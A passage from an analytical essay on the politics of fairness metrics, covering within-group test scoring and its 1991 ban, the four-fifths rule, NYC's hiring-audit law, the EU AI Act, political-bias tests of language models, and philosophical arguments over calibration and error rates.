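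### Forty-five black carpenters and ninety-one white ones

*Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of the committee's 1989 National Academies report, used a small study of working carpenters to explain the disagreement. Supervisors had rated the carpenters, and the committee applied arbitrary cutoffs to both the ratings and the test scores.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
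|---|---|---|
| Good worker, passed test | 60 | 8 |
| Good worker, failed test | 11 | 8 |
| Poor worker, passed test | 9 | 5 |
| Poor worker, failed test | 11 | 24 |
| Share of passers who were good workers | 87% | 62% |
| Share of good workers who failed | 15% | 50% |

An employer who compares people with the same test result would conclude that the test is too generous to black carpenters, because more of those who pass turn out to be poor workers. A good black carpenter would compare good workers instead, and the test would have turned away half of the good black carpenters and 15% of the good white ones. ProPublica and Northpointe later disagreed over the same two comparisons.

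The committee attributed the false rejections to the test's modest predictive power and did not accuse it of racial bias. The correlation between scores and job performance was about 0.3, so someone at the 16th percentile on the test would, on average, reach the 38th percentile on the job. Many low scorers are therefore good workers, whatever their race, and a group with more low scorers has more of its good workers turned away. The committee added a moral premise, that a test's errors should not fall more heavily on groups "already burdened by the effects of past and present discrimination".

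The National Academies then estimated the effects of adjusting scores. If employers saw 20% of majority applicants, they would see about 4% of minority applicants under raw-score ranking and 20% under within-group scoring. Within-group scoring would lower the correlation between score and performance from 0.22 to 0.20, or from 0.23 to 0.18 under less favourable assumptions. The National Academies considered this a small loss, but conceded that it would matter more to an employer with ten or twenty candidates for each job.

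The committee therefore recommended continuing to adjust scores, but in a different way. It called the failure to tell applicants about the different comparison groups "deceptive". It also suggested referring everyone who would qualify under either ranking. No white applicant would then lose a referral, although each would face more competitors. Wigdor, the committee's study director, and Sackett, a committee member, later described the underlying conflict as one between productivity and the equitable treatment of minorities.

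Gottfredson, an opponent of adjusting scores by race, replied using the committee's own example of carpenters. She simulated raising black carpenters' scores until good workers of both races passed at about the same rate. Six more good black carpenters would pass, but so would twelve more poor ones, and 55% of the black carpenters who passed would then be poor workers. With only 45 people and an assumed link between scores and performance, the simulation illustrates the trade-off but can't show how large it usually is. She also pointed out that the remedy did not match the complaint that the test rejected good workers. Eleven good white carpenters had failed, and an adjustment by race would do nothing for them. Among black applicants, it would first help the highest scorers, who were not the ones the test had wrongly rejected.

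Gottfredson's most serious charge was that the committee had disguised a political choice as a scientific one. It had claimed "scientific grounds" for adjusting scores, which overstated what the figures could establish. In the detailed chapter, however, the committee acknowledged that psychometrics alone could not settle how to use the scores fairly, and it presented its conclusion as its own judgement. Gottfredson's objection also applies to anyone who treats Cleary's rule as the neutral alternative. She suggested putting explicit values on each kind of success and error, much as Petersen and Novick had proposed.

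### The ban

In July 1990 the Labor Department proposed suspending the test for about two years while it carried out research, and 1,523 respondents commented. Those who wanted to keep the test included employers, unions, testing organisations and several state agencies. Groups representing particular kinds of workers generally supported the suspension.

Congress decided the matter before the U.S. Department of Labor did. Gottfredson recounts that the committee's definition of fairness had entered the legislative history of a 1990 civil rights bill, which the president vetoed. When this became public, the sponsors of the 1991 bill were already denying that it would impose quotas, and they accepted a ban on adjusted scores. Almost nobody in Congress opposed the ban. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful to adjust the results of employment tests, or use different cutoffs,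 on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The department wrote that both sides had "raised thoughtful arguments" but that the Act had made its own decision unnecessary. The department ended within-group scoring immediately and let states decide whether to keep the test.

White and Asian applicants with high raw scores moved back up the rankings at offices that still ranked people by the test. Black and Hispanic applicants lost the score adjustment that had given them equal referral rates. Employers lost a convenient protection against disparate impact claims, which could still arise from an unadjusted test.

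### What the law settled

The ban on within-group scoring is good evidence that the choice of a fairness metric was political in all the senses critics have in mind. It redistributed referrals, bound people who had no say, and settled a dispute that experts had left open. The Employment Service's earlier decision to use within-group scoring was also political. The Service introduced it without public debate, and most of the applicants it affected could not have objected because nobody had told them about it.

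But a vote in Congress does not show that either side had its facts wrong, or that every policy was equally defensible. Before 1981, offices had often referred people at random from everyone who scored above a low cutoff. The National Academies found that this method predicted performance much less well than within-group scoring and still sent employers fewer minority applicants. People who cared only about productivity and people who cared only about minority opportunity both had reason to reject it.

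Evidence could also help people choose between ways of adjusting scores. If scores are adjusted because the test predicts performance badly, the adjustment should shrink as the test improves. The committee described a method that does this by adding (1 − r²)m to each minority applicant's score, where r is the correlation between scores and performance and m is the gap between the groups' average scores. At a correlation of 0.3, this closes 91% of the gap, and with a perfect test it would close none. Within-group scoring closes the whole gap however good the test is, so its supporters need another reason, such as a belief in proportional representation.

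The law did not end the pressure on employers either. By 1994 personnel psychologists were promoting "banding", which treats scores as equal when the difference between them could easily be due to chance. An employer can then choose minority applicants first within each band. Gottfredson calculated that on one widely used test a band could be 0.96 standard deviations wide, almost as large as the average gap of 0.97 between black and white test takers.

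## Fairness measures in current law and government policy

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned adjusted test scores, but it also wrote disparate impact into the statute. Congress did not say how large a difference between groups must be before an employer has to justify a hiring practice. Federal agencies had already set a threshold in 1978. American employers and software vendors still use it, although the Trump administration is trying to remove it.

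### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures jointly with three other agencies. The guidelines use the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below the threshold of four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, also called disparate impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

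Suppose 60 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 50 black applicants pass a screening test. The selection rates are 60% and 40%, so the impact ratio is 40 / 60 = 0.67, below the threshold of 0.8. If four more black applicants passed, the selection rate for black applicants would rise to 48% and the ratio to 0.8. The employer could reach the same ratio by failing ten more white applicants, but then no more black applicants would pass.

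The four-fifths rule is a loose form of demographic parity, because it doesn't account for who could do the job well. Ability is considered at the next stage, when the employer can defend its test with a validation study showing that scores predict job performance. A low ratio therefore requires the employer to justify the test but does not prove discrimination. This helps rejected applicants, who rarely have the performance records needed to show that a test is a poor predictor. Employers pay for the study, but those with ratios above 0.8 can usually expect the agencies not to take action against them.

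According to the testing consultant Dan Biddle, a California advisory panel chose the 0.8 threshold in 1971 as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%. It does not follow from any theory of fairness. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification* treats it as a rule of thumb for directing enforcement towards serious gaps. Because the rule compares acceptance rates, it can miss large differences in rejection rates. If a background check clears 96% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.83 and the check passes, even though the second group is rejected five times as often.

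The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (May 2023) explained how these requirements could apply to hiring software. The agency removed the document from its website in January 2025, after the change of administration.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to publish impact ratios for the automated tools they use to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must check each tool for bias every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first anywhere to require independent bias audits of algorithmic systems.

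The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. The combined categories would reveal the disparity at the employer in the earlier example, which hired black people and women at the average rate but black women at half that rate. If a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the auditor finds the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample, then divides each share by the highest group's share.

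The median can be far from the score that gets someone an interview. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 men and 250 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 50 applicants and 40 of them are men, it interviews 8% of the men and 2% of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

The law does not require auditors to check validity, meaning whether the tool predicts who will do the job well. Nor does it require them to report error rates, so the audit counts a qualified applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects the same as a rejected applicant who is unqualified. The audit does not cover disability or age, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating it, although the figure might help someone sue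 under another law.

These choices make audits cheap, since the auditor needs only selection decisions or scores and demographic data. They also give an employer with an embarrassing ratio a reason to decide that the law does not apply. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, a phrase the city defines narrowly, and employers first judge for themselves whether their tools qualify.

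Few employers seem to have published the required documents. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have concluded that theirs fall outside the definition. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, which is a serious weakness in a law that depends on disclosure.

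The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, and its 311 hotline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about them. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 that it had missed. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The law is still in force and uses the same metric.

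### How pooled data hide disparities

One vendor often supplies many employers, and New York's rules allow an audit to combine data from several of them under certain conditions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study by Stanford researchers, suggests that such an audit could miss a great deal. The researchers obtained a vendor's recommendations on 4 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,700 job postings at 150 employers in 11 sectors. The vendor's software marked each application "recommend" or "do not recommend" for the employer.

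The researchers found no adverse impact when they pooled all the recommendations. But when they applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately, they found that 26% of black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to a position where the software's recommendations showed adverse impact against their group. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, their Stanford HAI summary, estimates that equal recommendation rates would have advanced 40,000 more applications from these two groups, about 1% of all the applications in the study.

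An invented example with two jobs shows how this can happen.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Finance job | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs together | 160 of 400 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 1.00 |

The software fails the four-fifths rule for both jobs, against white applicants in the warehouse and black applicants in finance, but its combined figures show no disparity. Those figures suit the vendor but don't help a black applicant who wants to work in finance. Pooling is legitimate when an employer has too few applicants to calculate a reliable ratio, such as a dozen, but the Stanford data average more than 2,000 applications per posting.

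The researchers write that the software "discriminated" in the positions that failed the four-fifths rule. Failing the rule doesn't support a claim that strong, since an employer could still try to show that the recommendations predict job performance. The figures also cover recommendations, not hires, and employers may have overruled some of the recommendations.

The study also found that when many employers use the same software, the same person can be rejected everywhere. If each application had an even chance and the decisions were independent, someone who applied ten times would be rejected every time in about one in a thousand cases. With this vendor's software, an applicant had to apply 25 times to bring that risk below one in a thousand. The researchers also analysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, where the rate of total rejection was very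 close to what independent decisions would produce. No group metric would detect this problem. An impact ratio, for example, compares groups, so it could be 1 for every job even if the software rejected some people every time.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Its stated objection was that such liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes, a phrase the Justice Department later quoted. The EEOC then halted its investigations of such claims, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, and the Education Department dropped its own rule in July 2026, according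 to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

The administration's fullest argument is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion issued on 9 June at the EEOC's request. It argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes, and that employers who fear being sued over unequal outcomes will make decisions based on race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009.

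The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would count as job-related unless they had no plausible connection to the job. A rejected applicant would have to prove that one specific practice caused the disparity and find an alternative that worked equally well for the employer with less effect on her group. This would be hard for someone rejected by software she cannot inspect.

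Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, rejects the claim that the law forces employers to favour some groups in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She points out that the law protects people of every race and forbids only unjustified disparate impact, so an employer can keep a test that measures what the job requires if no less discriminatory alternative exists. She also values the law as a check on whether hiring tools work. In 2021 the EEOC used it to help women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test. The company could not link the test to the job, and many of the women had already driven trucks successfully.

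In July, Burrows and other former officials published a longer rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They argue that Title VII has always covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the employer intended. They also criticise the opinion's reliance on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in the New Haven case.

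Part of this disagreement is factual. New Haven acted on race because it feared a lawsuit, but one city's example does not show how common this is. The four-fifths rule creates some temptation to do the same, because an employer can always improve its ratio by changing who passes. But the ban on adjusted scores already rules out the most direct method, and an employer with a valid test has a defence whatever its ratio. The administration's case is therefore stronger if that defence is too expensive or uncertain to rely on. The Office of Legal Counsel offers some support for this by counting 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one kind of validation study. A government worried about that cost could simplify the requirements and keep the four-fifths threshold. The administration's more basic objection is moral and legal, and studying employers' behaviour would not resolve it.

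The four-fifths rule was still in the regulations in early December 2026. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November, effective January 2027. The EEOC had sent the plan to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but had not published a final rule. Rescission alone would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines. It would also leave Title VII in place, so applicants and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact cases. The June opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains. Employers would face less federal scrutiny but would lose an official method for proving that their tests are valid.

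A separate proposal from the EEOC (2026) would end the annual reports in which larger private employers count their workers by race, sex and job category. Local Law 144 takes its racial and ethnic categories from the federal form used for those reports, so New York's auditors may end up using categories from a form that no longer exists.

### The EU AI Act and who fills in the metric

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires checks for bias but does not say which metric to use. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Developers of these systems must examine their training and testing data for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Their technical documentation must also describe the metrics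 they used to measure potentially discriminatory effects.

The developer therefore initially chooses the fairness metric. For most high-risk systems, it also assesses its own compliance without review by an outside body. A company selling hiring software could report that its scores are calibrated within each group and say little about how many qualified women the software rejects. Regulators could challenge that choice. A rejected applicant could also sue under Europe's older discrimination laws, but she may never see the technical documentation.

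The choice of fairness metric may partly move to standards committees. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards for the EU AI Act. Once the EU officially lists a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. If a standard recommended one fairness metric, many companies would probably adopt it to gain that protection. Who sits on the committee would then matter more than what legislators said about bias.

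Leaving the metric open lets a developer choose a measure that suits the system. A fixed rule on selection rates, for example, would have missed the bias in the hospital software. But it also lets a developer look for a measure that its product passes. Europe has little experience of either effect, because the 2026 amendments that widened access to sensitive data also postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit until December 2027.

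### Certifying face recognition when metrics disagree

A laboratory that certifies face recognition software has to decide in advance what counts as a pass. The testing company Fime and academic partners concluded that no single fairness metric can reliably assess demographic bias in these systems (reported in Sanon, 2026, *Certifying fairness in face recognition*).

The difficulty comes partly from two kinds of error that differ greatly in size. The software makes a false match when it accepts a stranger as the owner of a phone or passport, and a false non-match when it fails to recognise the real owner. The figures below are invented.

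| | False matches per 100,000 attempts (group A, group B) | False non-matches (group A, group B) |
|---|---|---|
| System X | 1, 10 | 1%, 2% |
| System Y | 1, 2 | 1%, 4% |

A certifier who divides one group's false match rate by the other's will prefer system Y, where the ratio is two instead of ten. A certifier who adds the gaps in both error rates will prefer system X, where the total is about one percentage point instead of three. False matches are so rare that they hardly affect this total.

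Both calculations are correct. A bank worried about fraud may care most about false matches, and so may customers in group B whose accounts strangers could open. Customers the bank keeps locking out have more reason to care about false non-matches. Publishing both error rates for each group would let buyers apply their own priorities, but certification usually requires a yes-or-no decision, so the laboratory or its client still has to choose a limit for each error rate.

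### Political neutrality in language models

The US government has also begun to demand a different kind of fairness, between political views. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies not to buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, unless they follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

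The order justifies this with the example of an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the American founders, which was a factual error on any political view. But the order's main example of an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion, under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A sociologist who thinks research supports the existence of systemic racism could object that the order treats a factual question as dogma, and that its two principles conflict whenever the evidence favours one side. Supporters can answer that a government is entitled to specify what it buys, and that the order leaves companies free to sell other models to everyone else.

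The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must put the two principles into contracts and obtain basic documents from vendors, such as a summary of how the model works, along with a way for users to report bad answers. They can also request other information, such as the results of a vendor's own bias tests. The guidance does not prescribe a test or a passing score, so companies largely choose how to test for bias, as they do in Europe. Two of the largest had already published their own tests when the guidance came out.

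OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics. The company wrote five versions of each question, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative wording, and had another model grade the answers from 0 (neutral) to 1 (biased). The grader scored an answer as more biased if it presented political opinions as the model's own, covered only one side where several were legitimate, refused to engage without good reason, dismissed the user's viewpoint, or amplified the user's anger.

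OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, whose scores reached 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias, but this is weak evidence about political conversations because most people use ChatGPT for other things. Strongly worded liberal questions pulled answers away from neutrality more than strongly worded conservative ones did. Some people could also reject OpenAI's definition of bias. A climate scientist might think that covering two sides of a settled question is itself a bias, and a campaigner might say that calm answers to people describing an injustice favour the status quo.

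In November 2025 Anthropic published *Measuring Political Bias in Claude*, which compares a model's answers to pairs of opposing political requests. One request might ask for an argument for the Democratic position on health care, and the other for the Republican position. A model counts as even-handed if it helps equally well with both. The test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and a Claude model graded the answers. The test also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often the model refused.

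Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by xAI's Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), OpenAI's GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 (66%). The ranking depended on the measure. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of answers, compared with 28% for Sonnet 4.5. A higher figure isn't necessarily better, because a user who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the other side included. The companies have since replaced these models, so the scores are now more useful for comparing definitions of neutrality than for choosing a product.

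Anthropic's main measure resembles demographic parity, since it tests for equal treatment of both sides regardless of which is right. A model could score perfectly by writing two equally persuasive and equally false essays. The format also leaves out libertarians and socialists who disagree with both American parties, and people in other countries may find that both positions in a pair are to the left, or both to the right, of their own country's political center. Anthropic acknowledges that the test focuses on American politics and that other definitions of bias are reasonable.

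The grader is also disputed, because each company used its own model to mark the answers. Anthropic checked its grader against others and found that GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of individual judgements about even-handedness. Human raters agreed with each other or with the models less often, about 85% of the time. The models' closer agreement makes the scores easier to reproduce but not more neutral, since models trained on similar text may place the middle in the same spot.

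## Arguments that the choice is not political, or matters less than claimed

### One metric is correct

If one fairness metric were correct, a county could adopt it without taking a side. The philosopher Brian Hedden comes closest to showing that one is. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he describes a clearly fair method of prediction and checks which metrics it violates. Fairness does not require any metric that a perfectly fair method can violate.

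Hedden imagines that each person receives a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and that people are then randomly assigned to room A or room B. A forecaster predicts whose coins will land heads. She gives each person the number on their coin's label as a score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. She ignores the rooms, and no other method can be expected to do better.

Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, 10 of the 20 coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal.

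| Metric | What must be equal | Room A | Room B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% | No |
| Error-rate balance | False positive and false negative rates | 30% and 10% | 40% and 40% | No |
| Predictive parity | Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% | No |
| Equal average scores | Average score of people with heads, and with tails | 0.69 and 0.31 | 0.52 and 0.48 | No |
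| Calibration within groups | Share of heads at each score | Matches the score | Matches the score | Yes |

Hedden imagines a forecaster who predicts coin flips in two rooms and treats every coin alike. She satisfies calibration but violates the other ten fairness criteria Hedden tests. The impossibility proofs do not explain this, because they apply only when base rates differ, and the two rooms have the same base rate. Her accuracy differs because the coins in room B are nearly even and therefore harder to predict, so she makes eight mistakes there and four in room A.

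The argument also works with real defendants instead of coins. A researcher could take a calibrated risk score for a group of defendants and assign them to two rooms at random. The error rates might differ between the rooms, but no defendant would have been treated unfairly because of his room.

This is a strong argument against treating unequal error rates as unfair in themselves. Hedden accepts, however, that race, unlike a room, affects people's lives and the traits used to make predictions about them. He also accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of some other fault, and he doubts that calibration is enough to make a predictor fair.

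Critics have attacked both the coin example and the criterion it does not rule out, calibration. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply in which she and three colleagues argue that morally distinct kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. One difference is that a coin's label gives that coin's own chance of heads, while a risk score of 0.6 means that about 60% of people with similar records were arrested again. A defendant may object to losing his liberty because of what those people did. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that in ordinary settings such as hiring, we do not think a lack of calibration makes a process unfairly biased.

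A lender can also discriminate with a perfectly calibrated score. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. Suppose 90 minority and 10 majority applicants live in one neighbourhood. In each group, half have a 5% risk of default and half have a 35% risk. The bank gives everyone there a score of 20%, which is right on average for both groups. If it refuses anyone with a score above 10%, it turns away 45 minority applicants whose risk of default was only 5%.

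A more basic reply is that a good prediction is not enough to decide how to act, because the right decision also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill. If John is being prosecuted for assault, she should acquit him, because criminal law treats convicting an innocent person as much worse than freeing a guilty one. If Bill is suing John, she should find John liable with the same belief, because the two mistakes then matter about equally.

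People act on what they believe, so poorly calibrated risk scores can lead to unequal treatment. Hellman's conclusion that equal predictive accuracy is "ill-suited as a measure of fairness" is therefore too strong. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) estimates Americans' risk of diabetes with a formula that ignores race. Among Asian patients with a score of about 1.15%, close to 2% had diabetes. A clinic that tests everyone with a score above 1.5% would refuse these patients a test that it would have offered if it had known their risk.

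Calibration can also require scoring people by the group they belong to. Hedden considers a case in which the coins have no labels, but the forecaster knows that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B a 0.3 chance. She can then be calibrated only by scoring people according to their room. Hedden would accept this, but if the rooms were races, many people would object, and a court in the United States might too.

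Hedden's argument refutes the view that fair prediction always requires equal error rates. But his argument is mainly about predictions, and a county also has to decide whom to detain. He says that a fair prediction can lead to an unjust decision, and mentions different risk cutoffs for different groups as one possible remedy. Whether to use them is the kind of choice critics call political.

### Weighing costs instead of equalising rates

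Some researchers think decision-makers should consider what each policy does to people instead of comparing rates across groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel propose estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, then generally applying the same cutoff to everyone. The cutoff would be based on the decision's benefits and harms.

Their best example is diabetes screening. A test can catch the disease early, but it costs money and may mean losing a day's pay. Research suggests that screening typically benefits a patient whose risk of diabetes is above 1.5%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used national survey data on 18,000 adults to compare this cutoff with two parity rules, this time using a formula that included race.

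| Rule | Cutoff for white patients | Cutoff for Asian patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | 1.5% | 1.5% | Clinics test 76% of white and 93% of Asian patients |
| Demographic parity | About 1% | About 2.5% | Clinics test 85% of each group |
| Equal false negative rates | 0.9% | 2.5% | Clinics fail to test 0.7% of diabetics in each group |

Under either parity rule, clinics would test white patients whose risk is too low to justify the test and refuse Asian patients who could expect to benefit. On average, the affected patients in both groups would be worse off. Removing race from the formula would also cause nearly 14% of Asian patients to miss a worthwhile test and about 9% of white patients to have one that wasn't worthwhile.

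Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in a longer paper with the same title as the 2018 one, extend the argument to college admissions. They prove that if a college values both academic preparation and diversity, several popular fairness definitions almost always lead it to a poor policy, in that it could have admitted a class that was both better prepared and more diverse. One definition would force it to give every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their qualifications.

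The usual reply is that somebody has to set the costs. This is relatively easy for diabetes screening, because the same patient gives up a day's pay and benefits from an early diagnosis, and there are enough tests for everyone. It is harder when money is short. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city that offers free rides to people who might otherwise miss a court date and be arrested. Equal numbers of black and white residents had court dates, but black residents lived farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. With a budget of $10,000, the city could get 730 more people to court if it gave black residents about 30% of the rides, or 710 if it gave them half. The researchers call neither option correct, and when they polled 144 Americans, only 19% chose the policy that got the most people to court.

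People disagree much more about the costs of jail. Even at the lowest cost ratio that Chouldechova cites, the county in the earlier example should detain half of its defendants. Narayanan describes a study by the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a particular crime and spending a particular time in jail. They concluded that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing risk tool can identify people who meet this standard. Both approaches weigh costs, but Stevenson and Mayson's places a much higher value on liberty, and under it the county should detain few people or none.

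It also matters whose losses are counted. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, criticise common fairness metrics for covering only the people being judged and the immediate effects on them. A calculation of losses can also include possible victims, or the children of a detained father who loses his job. But somebody must decide whom to include, how far ahead to look, and how much weight to give each person's loss.

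People who agree on the harm can still measure it in different ways. The appendix to *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) points out that innocent people in jail can be counted as a share of everyone in jail or as a share of all innocent people. Under the single cutoff in the county example, group B seems slightly worse off by the first measure, and group A seems much worse off by the second.

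Corbett-Davies and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they ask people to recognise algorithms "as encoding policy choices", but they object to making those choices through parity rules. Their objection is persuasive when a rule harms members of both groups, but weaker when the groups have opposing interests, because any cost ratio then has to favour someone. Stating the ratio openly makes the value judgement easier to challenge, but setting it still gives someone as much power as picking a metric would.

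Some people also deny that consequences should decide everything. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that a patient may think it wrong to base medical decisions on race even if doing so improves those decisions. She may also fear that a formula containing race will encourage doctors to believe in inherent differences between races. Researchers could study whether it has that effect, but her objection to using race at all does not depend on what they find.

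### How large the conflict is in practice

A mathematical proof that fairness metrics conflict may not show that the conflict matters much. If an agency can make its decisions much more equal with almost no downside, it has less need to argue about which metric to sacrifice.

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) tested for a trade-off between fairness and accuracy in four programmes that had too few places or staff for everyone in need. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people likely to return to jail. San Jose, California, had to choose which apartment buildings to inspect for safety problems. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to help students at risk of dropping out, and the researchers focused on the 10,000 at highest risk in one region. The fourth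 case was hypothetical and used public data from a charity that raises money for classrooms.

The researchers measured fairness by recall, the share of people in need whom a programme reaches (one minus the false negative rate). They first ranked everyone by predicted need and selected those at the top. In Johnson County, this gave white people about 50% higher recall than non-white people, and the disparity reached 250% in El Salvador. The researchers then set a separate cutoff for each group to equalise recall, kept the total number of places the same, and tested the cutoffs on later data. The disparities shrank considerably, and the share of selected people or buildings that truly needed help changed by less than one percentage point in every case.

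A programme can sometimes improve the balance between groups while reaching almost as many people in need, because people near a cutoff often have almost the same risk. Suppose a programme with 500 places replaces 60 people whose risk is 40% with 60 people whose risk is 37%. It can expect to reach about two fewer people in need, which lowers their share of the places by about 0.4 percentage points, but reassigning those 60 places may greatly improve the balance between groups.

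The study is good evidence that equality need not greatly reduce accuracy, but weaker evidence about the choice of metric. The researchers compared fairness with accuracy, not one fairness metric with another, and had already chosen recall as their standard. They explain that false negatives matter most when a programme offers help, while false positives matter more when it punishes people. All four programmes offered something useful, so the results may not apply to decisions about jail. Someone who thinks that people with equal scores should have equal chances could also object to the separate cutoffs, even if they barely reduce accuracy.

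The harm can also be much greater. When the county court in the earlier example equalised both error rates, it wrongly detained 77 more people and missed 54 more offences. Its score had only three levels, and the two groups had very different risks.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko, Nov and Stoyanovich examined the conflict between fairness metrics in a 2023 conference paper. According to the blogger davidhoze, in *The Fairness Impossibility Theorem*, they found that the conflict becomes much less severe if practitioners tolerate deviations of just 2% to 10% from exact equality.

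A county that tolerated gaps of up to ten percentage points between groups could say that it met both predictive parity and error-rate balance, as the Broward County figures help to show. Among white defendants, 59% of those flagged were arrested again. The score missed 48% of the white defendants who were arrested again and wrongly flagged 23% of those who were not. If the county raised the cutoff for black defendants until 64% of those flagged were arrested again, the equation that links these rates would allow a false negative rate of 53% and a false positive rate of 28%. Each of the three rates would then differ between the groups by about five percentage points.

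But this change would remove the flag from nearly 800 black defendants. About 300 of them had no new arrest and would gain from the change. The other 480 or so were arrested again, so possible victims might lose from it. The remaining gap in false positive rates would represent about 90 black defendants, and whoever sets the five-point tolerance decides whether they have a complaint. Using different cutoffs by race could also face a legal challenge.

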